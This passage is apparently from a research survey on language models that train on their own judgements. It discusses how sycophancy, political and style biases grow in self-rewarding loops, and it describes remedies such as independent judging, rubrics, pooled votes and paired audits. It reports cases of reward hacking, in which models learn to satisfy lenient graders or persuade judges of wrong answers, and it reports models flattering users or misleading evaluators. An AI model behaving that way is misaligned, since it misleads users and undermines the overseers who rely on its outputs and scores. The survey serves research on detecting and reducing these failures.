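Training only on these pairs produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, making the small model's answers the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Yet they found no example in the training data of a model giving in to a user. The signal was spread thinly across many ordinary-looking answers, and their attempts to filter it out largely failed.

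The studies disagree partly because they used different tests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models (2026)* argues that the share of changed answers combines how strongly a user's claim moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. Later training changes the firmness much more than the influence of the user's claim, so an apparent rise in sycophancy may partly be a loss of confidence. Neither measure shows how models behave when giving advice, where they often have no answer to defend.

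Blank and colleagues' result matters for self-training because no human preference is needed to pass on sycophancy. If a loop always ranks the latest model's answers above an earlier version's, as in one of Roe and colleagues' experiments, the model could learn any difference in sycophancy between the versions. A loop that takes both answers from the same model avoids this contrast, but it can still select the more sycophantic answer if the judge rates it higher.

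### Ranking answers against written principles

Shapira and colleagues take their results as support for methods that rely on explicit rules or oversight by models, which could avoid copying the biases of human raters. The best-known method of this kind comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, who described it in *Constitutional AI*. It has two stages:

1. A model answers harmful requests, criticises its own answers according to a written principle, and rewrites them. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
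2. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

People wrote the principles and still labeled answers for helpfulness, but the language model replaced them as the judge of harmlessness. Human raters also compared the finished models. The paper describes a single pass through this process, so it doesn't show what many repetitions would do. It does report that with too much training, the model began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers, evidently because reassurance was an easy way to score well with the model judging harmlessness.

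Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes a process closer to a self-judging loop. Claude writes messages relevant to a desired trait, such as curiosity, and produces several answers to each. It then ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait, and a preference model learns from the rankings. Anthropic says this requires no human feedback on the individual answers, but that its researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

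In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to avoid sycophancy and flattery. The company says in the accompanying announcement that Claude uses the document to create training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses, and that outside experts commented on the document. Expert comments can improve the principles, but they don't show how Claude applies those principles when it ranks a particular set of responses.

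The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a similar method in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For open-ended questions, the company used the model's own verdicts, combined by voting, as feedback, and it credits this with better results in subjective evaluations. Human annotators checked a separate part of the data, the example answers for tasks such as creative writing and role-play. Voting, like averaging story ratings, would not remove a consistent preference, such as one for encouraging advice.

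Written principles make a judge's standard visible, but their wording can introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for 20 desirable-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. Its instructions for social harmony were to prefer answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, they also used instructions that put the opposite of each value first. They trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps under each set of instructions, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

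For all 20 values, the model trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. The average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The final average rates were 39.9% for the models trained to favour a value and 36.9% for their counterparts, compared with 37.9% after training with neutral instructions. The instructions for supportiveness produced the largest gap, at 6 points.

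These effects are small, and the researchers had searched through 3,602 values for ones likely to produce them. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. The judge also stayed the same throughout, so the growing gap shows a model gradually learning the judge's fixed preference, not a judge becoming more biased through its own training.

Targeted training can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7 and measured half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in that area, with improvements in other areas too. Sycophancy therefore doesn't inevitably grow from one generation of a model to the next.

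### Social and political bias

A model can have two kinds of political bias, and AI feedback could strengthen either. It may lean towards one side regardless of who is asking, or towards the user's side. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward can favour agreement with opposing views on the same topic. A standard political questionnaire that includes no information about the user would not detect this. In Yang, Zehr and colleagues' study, the final versions of all three models sided with the user in more than 90% of cases on a test of opinions about politics, philosophy and language research.

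Much of OLMo 3's increase came after preference training, in a stage that used verifiable rewards, where its score on that test rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Checking answers in mathematics or code evidently does little to restrain a habit that the checks don't score. The same stage raised Tülu 3's score by only 1.5 points, so the increase isn't always large.

There is less evidence on a fixed political lean. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI system should follow. They trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on principles written by Anthropic, using AI feedback for both. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias across nine categories, including age, race and disability, in a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information. The two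 models gave similar results on a test of political opinions.

The choice of principles had no detectable effect on political lean, but this result can't show whether AI feedback itself moved both models in the same direction. The researchers also didn't repeat the training to see whether a bias would build up. GPT-2's rightward drift came from imitating its own text, without any feedback. Researchers have therefore shown that the instructions given to a judge can affect social bias, but not that repeated self-judging steadily amplifies a political lean.

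### The loop through people

A model's influence on its users can also affect later training data. People adopt some of the model's views, and the next model learns from what they write afterwards. Human judgement can serve as an outside standard for advice only while it stays reasonably independent of the model.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested several steps in this process. Participants judged whether groups of faces were, on average, more sad or more happy, and chose "more sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their judgements chose it 65% of the time, amplifying the slight human bias. When new participants saw the network's answers, their share of "more sad" judgements rose from about 50% to 56%. Interacting with other people did not have this effect.

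Advice can change how people judge themselves. In one experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI (2026)* describes another experiment in which sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

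Someone who leaves such a conversation more certain of being right may rate the advice highly, post about the conflict online, or give another assistant a one-sided account of it. Any of these could become training data for a later model. The experiments measured the effect on people, but did not include training a new model on what those people wrote or rated.

Models and the people they learn from could slowly pull each other's views in one direction, though other influences could limit the drift. Suppose each new model leans 3 points further in some direction than the people it learns from, and people then move a tenth of the way towards it. Their views shift by 0.3 points per round, or 3 points over ten rounds, and the drift continues without limit. If experience and other sources also pull people a tenth of the way back to the view they would hold without the model, people settle 3 points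 from that view and the model settles 6 points from it. The size of the drift therefore depends heavily on people's other influences, which may weaken if an assistant becomes their main source of advice.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied the whole loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They propose that it can entrench existing beliefs, reduce the diversity of opinion and eventually lock in false beliefs. Their simulations with language models supported the idea. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they also found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out.

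The real-world pattern fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish the cause. A new model version can attract different users, be used for different tasks or change how people phrase their requests, and any of these could reduce measured diversity. To show that the loop causes the reduction, researchers would have to follow the same users over several model generations, compare them with people who don't use the models, and trace how the users' changed views entered later training data.

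## Ways to weaken the loop

A developer can interrupt a self-training loop when the judge reaches its verdict, when training acts on the verdict, or between rounds. Most of the remedies researchers have tested change the verdict. The least resource-intensive one adds only a rule about what the judge must write first, and needs no new data or second model.

### An answer before the verdict

After self-training, Zhou's judge approved about nine in ten wrong answers to school mathematics problems. When told to solve each problem itself and reject answers it was unsure about, it still approved 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then had the judge write down its own result before comparing it with the model's answer, and accept that answer only if the two matched. In a test on 128 problems, the judge then approved only 1.2% of wrong answers, although it could see the model's answer throughout. A Llama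 judge approved 3.5% under the same rule.

A judge that works independently can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

share of wrong answers approved ≤ share of those problems that the judge gets wrong

Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems, so the ceiling was 7%. Its 71.9% under the first instruction was about ten times that, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its calculation.

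Zhou also used a stricter version, in which the judge never saw the model's answer, as the training reward. Over three runs, this judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's approval rate for wrong answers rose from 65% to 89%. The stricter version stopped the inflated verdicts, but the model's accuracy in mathematics barely changed.

The conditions favoured the judge because Zhou had made the writer answer without its usual reasoning. The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge and only about 20% as a writer. If the judge and writer work the same way, the judge loses this advantage. A judge that reaches $100 for the coat in 60% of its attempts and $96 in 30% will give those answers average rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, so the loop will strengthen the wrong answer, $100, much as a majority vote would.

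Zhou's programming test also shows that this method, which needs no answer key, depends on the judge's skill at the task. For an 8-billion-weight judge choosing among 16 programs, writing its own solution first cut the gap between its approval rate and the true pass rate from 38 to 23 points. For a 1.7-billion-weight judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

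### Committing to a poem or a hard choice

Because no two poems match, a judge that wrote its own poem first could reward only resemblance to it, which would build self-preference into the scoring. Zhou suggests that for open-ended work a judge might instead commit to a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, but leaves this to future research.

Before reading a eulogy, for example, the judge could write down that it should mention something only this person did, and that her brother should be able to read it aloud without stumbling. These criteria would make it harder for the judge to invent a reason for favoring a line about the stars. But the same model writes the criteria, and its bias toward such lines may lead it to ask for "a luminous closing image".

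*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends basing criteria on expert guidance, weighting them by importance and making each one checkable on its own. The expert guidance brings in judgement from outside the loop. Checking each criterion separately suits a medical answer better than a poem, where a plain line may work only because of the line before it.

A grader can also apply fixed criteria leniently. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists cases in which the grading model gave full credit to answers that met only one of a criterion's two conditions, or that included fewer items than the criterion required. A model in training could learn to stop once it has done enough to earn the credit.

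*MetaRubric* (2026) applies a similar ordering rule to changes in the criteria. A reference panel judges new answers by the original criteria before it sees a proposed revision, so it can't adjust its judgement to suit the revision. The panel also has no access to the training reward.

Consistent scores don't show that the criteria are right. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a rubric that five judges used to score empathic support. Cutting it to seven criteria left the rankings almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.96, but the paper doesn't claim that those seven are the correct components of empathy. A rubric that always rewarded reassurance could be just as stable.

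Before judging a reply to the woman who wants to open a pottery studio, the judge could write down what would make resigning reasonable, perhaps six months' savings or several regular customers. She has three months' savings, so an encouraging reply would have to explain why her case is an exception. The judge could also assess her plan as if it were a stranger's, then check whether the reply matches that assessment. Li and colleagues found that models judged strangers more frankly than users, so this might reveal some problems that the reply left out to be tactful. Neither method would correct a judge that gives too little weight to financial risk, because the same bias would affect both its criteria and its assessment of a stranger's plan.

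### Measuring a self-made reward

A loop can also draw its reward from several models. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) developed three measures of what goes wrong with one model's vote, then tested a reward based on several models.

Take two problems with ten answers each. On the coat problem, the vote rewards six answers of $100 and denies a reward to three of $96. On an easier problem, it rewards exactly the eight right answers. Pooling the 20 answers gives these values:

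| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | average difference between the reward used and the one an answer key would give | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| Self-feedback | 1 − average difference between the reward used and the one the model's own vote would give | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Skew | (right answers denied a reward / wrong answers rewarded) − (right answers / wrong answers) | 3/6 − 11/9 = −0.72 |

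Self-feedback is at its maximum because the model's vote alone sets the reward. Skew would be zero if errors were equally common for right and wrong answers. A negative value means that wrong answers receive too much reward, and Tan and colleagues found that self-rewarding methods drift in this direction.

They then tested which errors matter by using the true answers to correct some of the rewards during majority-vote training. A small Qwen model reached 57.6% on arithmetic problems with no corrections. It reached 74.8% when they restored every reward that the vote had wrongly denied, and 96.0% when they instead removed every reward for a wrong answer. Removing 30% of the rewards for wrong answers gave 75.4%.

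The vote made more generous errors than harsh ones, so the percentages refer to different totals and the test doesn't show that each generous error does more harm. It does suggest that a loop gains most of the benefit by learning nothing when its vote is wrong. If $100 earns no reward, every answer to the coat problem scores zero and training on it doesn't change the model. However, such problems are hard to recognise without an answer key.

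### Pooling two models' answers

Tan and colleagues' method looks for these problems in the disagreement between models:

1. Two copies of a model each write eight answers to a problem.
2. Software pools the 16 answers. Each answer's reward combines the result of the pooled vote with the answer's share of the pool.
3. When the copies are confident and agree, the vote counts for more. When they are not, training uses fewer of the majority's answers, and less common answers keep some of their reward.
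4. Each copy trains on a different part of the data. At the end, the researchers merge the copies' weights into one model.

If the first copy gives $100 five times and $96 twice, while the second gives $100 twice and $96 six times, $96 wins the pooled vote by eight to seven. Pooling fails if both copies give the wrong answer, $100, more often. Rewarding each answer according to its share of the pooled votes would reduce the error but still favour $100.

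The table compares this method with the most accurate alternative that used only self-generated rewards. The competition results come from a 7-billion-weight model and two copies, while the arithmetic results come from a 1.5-billion-weight model and four copies.

| Training reward | Competition accuracy | At least one right in 8 | Arithmetic accuracy | At least one right in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
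| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Best self-rewarding rival | 35.3% | 51.2% | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| Pooled reward | 37.5% | 52.8% | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |

On competition problems, Tan and colleagues report that training with the pooled reward beat the best rival method by 2.2 percentage points (6.2% in relative terms) and came within 1.4 points (3.6%) of training with answers. On arithmetic problems, which the researchers generated themselves so that the model couldn't have memorised them, it scored almost 22 points lower than training with answers.

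The arithmetic model's chance of producing at least one right answer in 16 attempts also fell, from 89.2% before training to 75.8% after. Pooling therefore weakened the loop's tendency to discard right answers but didn't eliminate it.

The copies start as the same model, so they share its original errors and differ only because they are trained separately. In the competition experiment, the pooled vote's advantage over the average copy rose from 0.5 points to 4.9, then fell to 2.1 by the end. Running two copies also takes about twice the memory. The method doesn't need an answer key, but it does need a way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing, which rules out most creative writing.

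### Why a panel can share one mistake

Suppose three judges each approve half of all wrong answers, and an answer passes only if all three approve it. If their errors are independent, 12.5% of wrong answers pass. If instead half of the wrong answers look tidy, and each judge approves 80% of the tidy ones and 20% of the others, about 26% pass, even though each judge still approves half overall. If training then makes all the wrong answers tidy, 51% pass.

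Zhou found this pattern with a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Before self-training, the panel unanimously approved 44% of the Qwen writer's wrong answers. Afterwards it approved 65% on average over three runs. In the run Zhou analysed most closely, it approved 55%, compared with the 47% expected if the models' errors had been independent. The strictest model alone approved 57%, so the panel barely improved on it. The panel also approved only about 64% of the right answers.

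Training against the panel made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that the panel approved unanimously rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. A larger Qwen judge that wasn't used in training also approved more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%, so the writer had evidently learned something that persuades judges in general.

Zhou's panel judges whether a finished answer looks right, whereas Tan and colleagues' copies each solve the problem themselves. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results, since a tidy presentation can't influence a model that hasn't seen it.

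Judges of essays and advice don't have that option, because they must read the text. A panel can still cancel out one member's quirk, but not a preference that most members share, such as the liking for long answers that Mikhailov and colleagues found in ten of twelve judges.

### From checking to taste

Training the judge on tasks with known answers might make it more reliable on tasks without them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *URPO* with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that both wrote and judged answers.

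For the first 100 steps, the model solved mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and ranked answers that people or other models had already ranked. Its reward for a ranking was

share of pairs in the right order − share of pairs in the wrong order

Training then expanded to include open-ended requests. The model wrote eight answers to each request, scored them and trained on its own scores, while it continued training on the problems and rankings.

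With GPT-4o as the judge, the finished model scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2 for a model trained with a separate judge and 41.6 for the untrained model. The gain is modest, and no human readers checked it.

Lu and colleagues also varied the training data and measured the model's judgement on RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two answers. Random guessing scores about 50%.

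| Judge's training data | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 65.6% | 46.6% | 57.2% |
| Rankings only (the separate judge) | 96.7% | 63.8% | 83.6% |
| Rankings and checkable problems | 94.7% | 73.7% | 85.2% |
| Rankings and open-ended requests | 93.2% | 71.7% | 84.7% |
| Checkable problems and open-ended requests | 76.4% | 48.9% | 62.4% |

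Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning skill transfers to judging, since adding checkable problems to the rankings raised the overall score from 83.6% to 85.2%. But adding open-ended requests in place of the checkable problems raised it nearly as much. Without the rankings, the judge still scored at about chance on difficult chat. Most of the model's ability to judge what people prefer evidently came from the rankings, and the checkable problems could not replace them.

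The 85.2% score also comes from a version that never trained on its own verdicts, so it isn't evidence that writing and judging improved each other. RewardBench includes categories for reasoning and safety, so a higher overall score doesn't necessarily mean the model judges prose better.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found another way to use known answers. A model often can't find the flaw in its own solution but can when it is shown a correct one. They trained a judge to give the same verdicts and criticism as a copy of itself that could see the correct solution, so that the trained judge could work without it.

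They tested it on hard math problems that were new to the judge, with a writer that revised its solutions for up to 20 rounds. With an untrained judge, scores rose while accuracy stalled at 20.6%. With the trained judge, accuracy reached 27.4%. At the same acceptance rate, solutions accepted by the trained judge were roughly three to five times as likely to be right as those accepted by an untrained judge. The method also worked in science. It needs an answer key only to train the judge.

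These tests covered only subjects that have right answers. For essays, a developer might show the judge an editor's revision of each draft and train it to predict the editor's objections. If that worked, the judge would learn one editor's taste, which could still be useful if the developer knew whose taste it was.

### Smaller steps and fewer rounds

One way to weaken the loop is to limit how far training moves the model toward the judge's preferences, without changing those preferences. Restarting each round from the original model does this. In Roe and colleagues' preference training, restarting usually prevented traits from growing, but it can't remove a bias that the original model already has.

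Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, soften the update when the judge changes its mind between rounds. Their reward for an answer is the increase in its log-probability since the start of training, so it favours text that earlier rounds have already made more likely. The current model and the previous version both rank five answers to each prompt. Consistency, C, is the share of answer pairs that the two versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Training then minimises

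C × loss for preferring the higher-ranked answer + (1 − C) × loss for preferring the lower-ranked one

If C is 1, this is ordinary DPO, where widening the gap between the answers always lowers the loss. With a lower C, the loss is smallest when the expression inside DPO's log, σ(…), equals C, so widening the gap past that point no longer helps. At C = 0.5, a model that starts as a copy of the reference model is already at that minimum, so the loss doesn't push it in either direction.

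The table gives average accuracy on five tests, four of them multiple-choice and one in school mathematics.

| Method | Llama 2: start, round 1, round 2 | Llama 3: start, round 1, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 49.4%, 48.0%, 40.1% | 80.2%, 81.0%, 80.7% |
| With a penalty for moving away from the original model | 49.4%, 48.4%, 48.1% | 80.2%, 81.0%, 81.8% |
| Softened by a fixed amount | 49.4%, 48.2%, 50.0% | 80.2%, 80.9%, 81.3% |
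| Softened by consistency (CREAM) | 49.4%, 48.8%, 50.5% | 80.2%, 81.7%, 83.4% |
| Outside reward model, helped by answer labels | 49.4%, 58.9%, 59.4% | 80.2%, 83.1%, 82.1% |

Most of Llama 2's recovery came from softening the update itself, since softening it by a fixed amount worked nearly as well as basing the amount on measured consistency. Measuring consistency made a larger difference for Llama 3. The measure gives one value for a whole round, so it slows training on both clear and doubtful pairs.

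CREAM doesn't need reference answers, so in principle it could help with stories or advice. But it only detects preferences that change from one round to the next, so it would give full weight to a judge that always favours the longer answer. In the Llama 3 runs, consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.92, although the judge's rankings agreed with the correct ones at most about 70% of the time.

The number of rounds also matters. In the same table, Llama 2 lost about one point in the first round of plain self-rewarding and eight in the second. Stopping after the first round would have avoided most of the loss, but a developer needs some outside measure to know when to stop, and such a measure is hard to find for writing.

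### Fresh judgements from people

People can enter the loop as judges of the training pairs. Their effect depends on how many pairs they judge and on which way they lean:

overall lean = people's share of pairs × people's lean + model's share × model's lean

In the pottery example, the model favoured encouraging replies by 0.2 points. If people favour caution by 0.2 and judge a tenth of the pairs, the combined judgements still favour encouragement by 0.16. People would have to judge half the pairs to cancel the model's bias. If they also prefer encouragement, having them judge more pairs won't help.

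Using people's verdicts to train the judge may be cheaper, because the judge can apply what it learns to many new answers. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a judge needs some of these rankings but soon gains little from more. Training on two rankings per checkable problem instead of one raised their judge's RewardBench score by only 0.2 points.

Human raters have biases too. Zhou cites work by Sharma and others in which both human raters and reward models rated convincing answers above correct ones, and work by Wen and others in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators. When a user asks for advice about a plan, other people may be less inclined to approve of it, though they know less about the situation. People who already rely on the model may have absorbed some of its views, so a developer would do well to include raters who rarely use it.

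Scoring a model's writing separately for several groups of raters can reveal disagreements that an average hides, such as between readers who like spare prose and those who like ornate prose. A developer can then reject an update that clearly makes the writing worse for either group, or train the model to ask which style the user wants. This costs more, and someone still has to choose the groups and decide what to do when they disagree.

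### Paired audits

A paired audit tests whether the judge rewards a suspect feature. OpenAI's search for the source of its goblins used a looser version, comparing rewards for different answers to the same task. A stricter audit changes one text and keeps the rest the same:

effect of the feature = average of (score with it − score without it)

A developer could test the line about the stars by taking 400 eulogies that contain it, removing it from each, and having both the judge and readers score the two versions. If the line raises the judge's score by 0.3 points but lowers readers' scores by 0.1, the judge overrates it by 0.4 points. Removing a different line from the same eulogies would show how much of the difference comes from making the text shorter or less smooth.

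The judge can score 800 texts quickly. At three minutes per text, people would need 40 hours to read them all once, and three separate groups would need 120 hours in total. Small preferences take even more work to detect. A developer would need about 3,100 comparisons to reliably detect that readers choose one style 52.5% of the time rather than 50%, but only about 200 to detect a 60% preference.

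A loop can make the weaker preference easier to find, but only after doing some harm. In the earlier example with large batches, a style that won 52.5% of comparisons grew from half of the model's output to 73% after ten rounds. A developer can therefore save readers' time by first asking them about the features that have changed most since the loop began.

The audit should also come before the outputs enter another model's training data. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins only after it had started training GPT-5.5.
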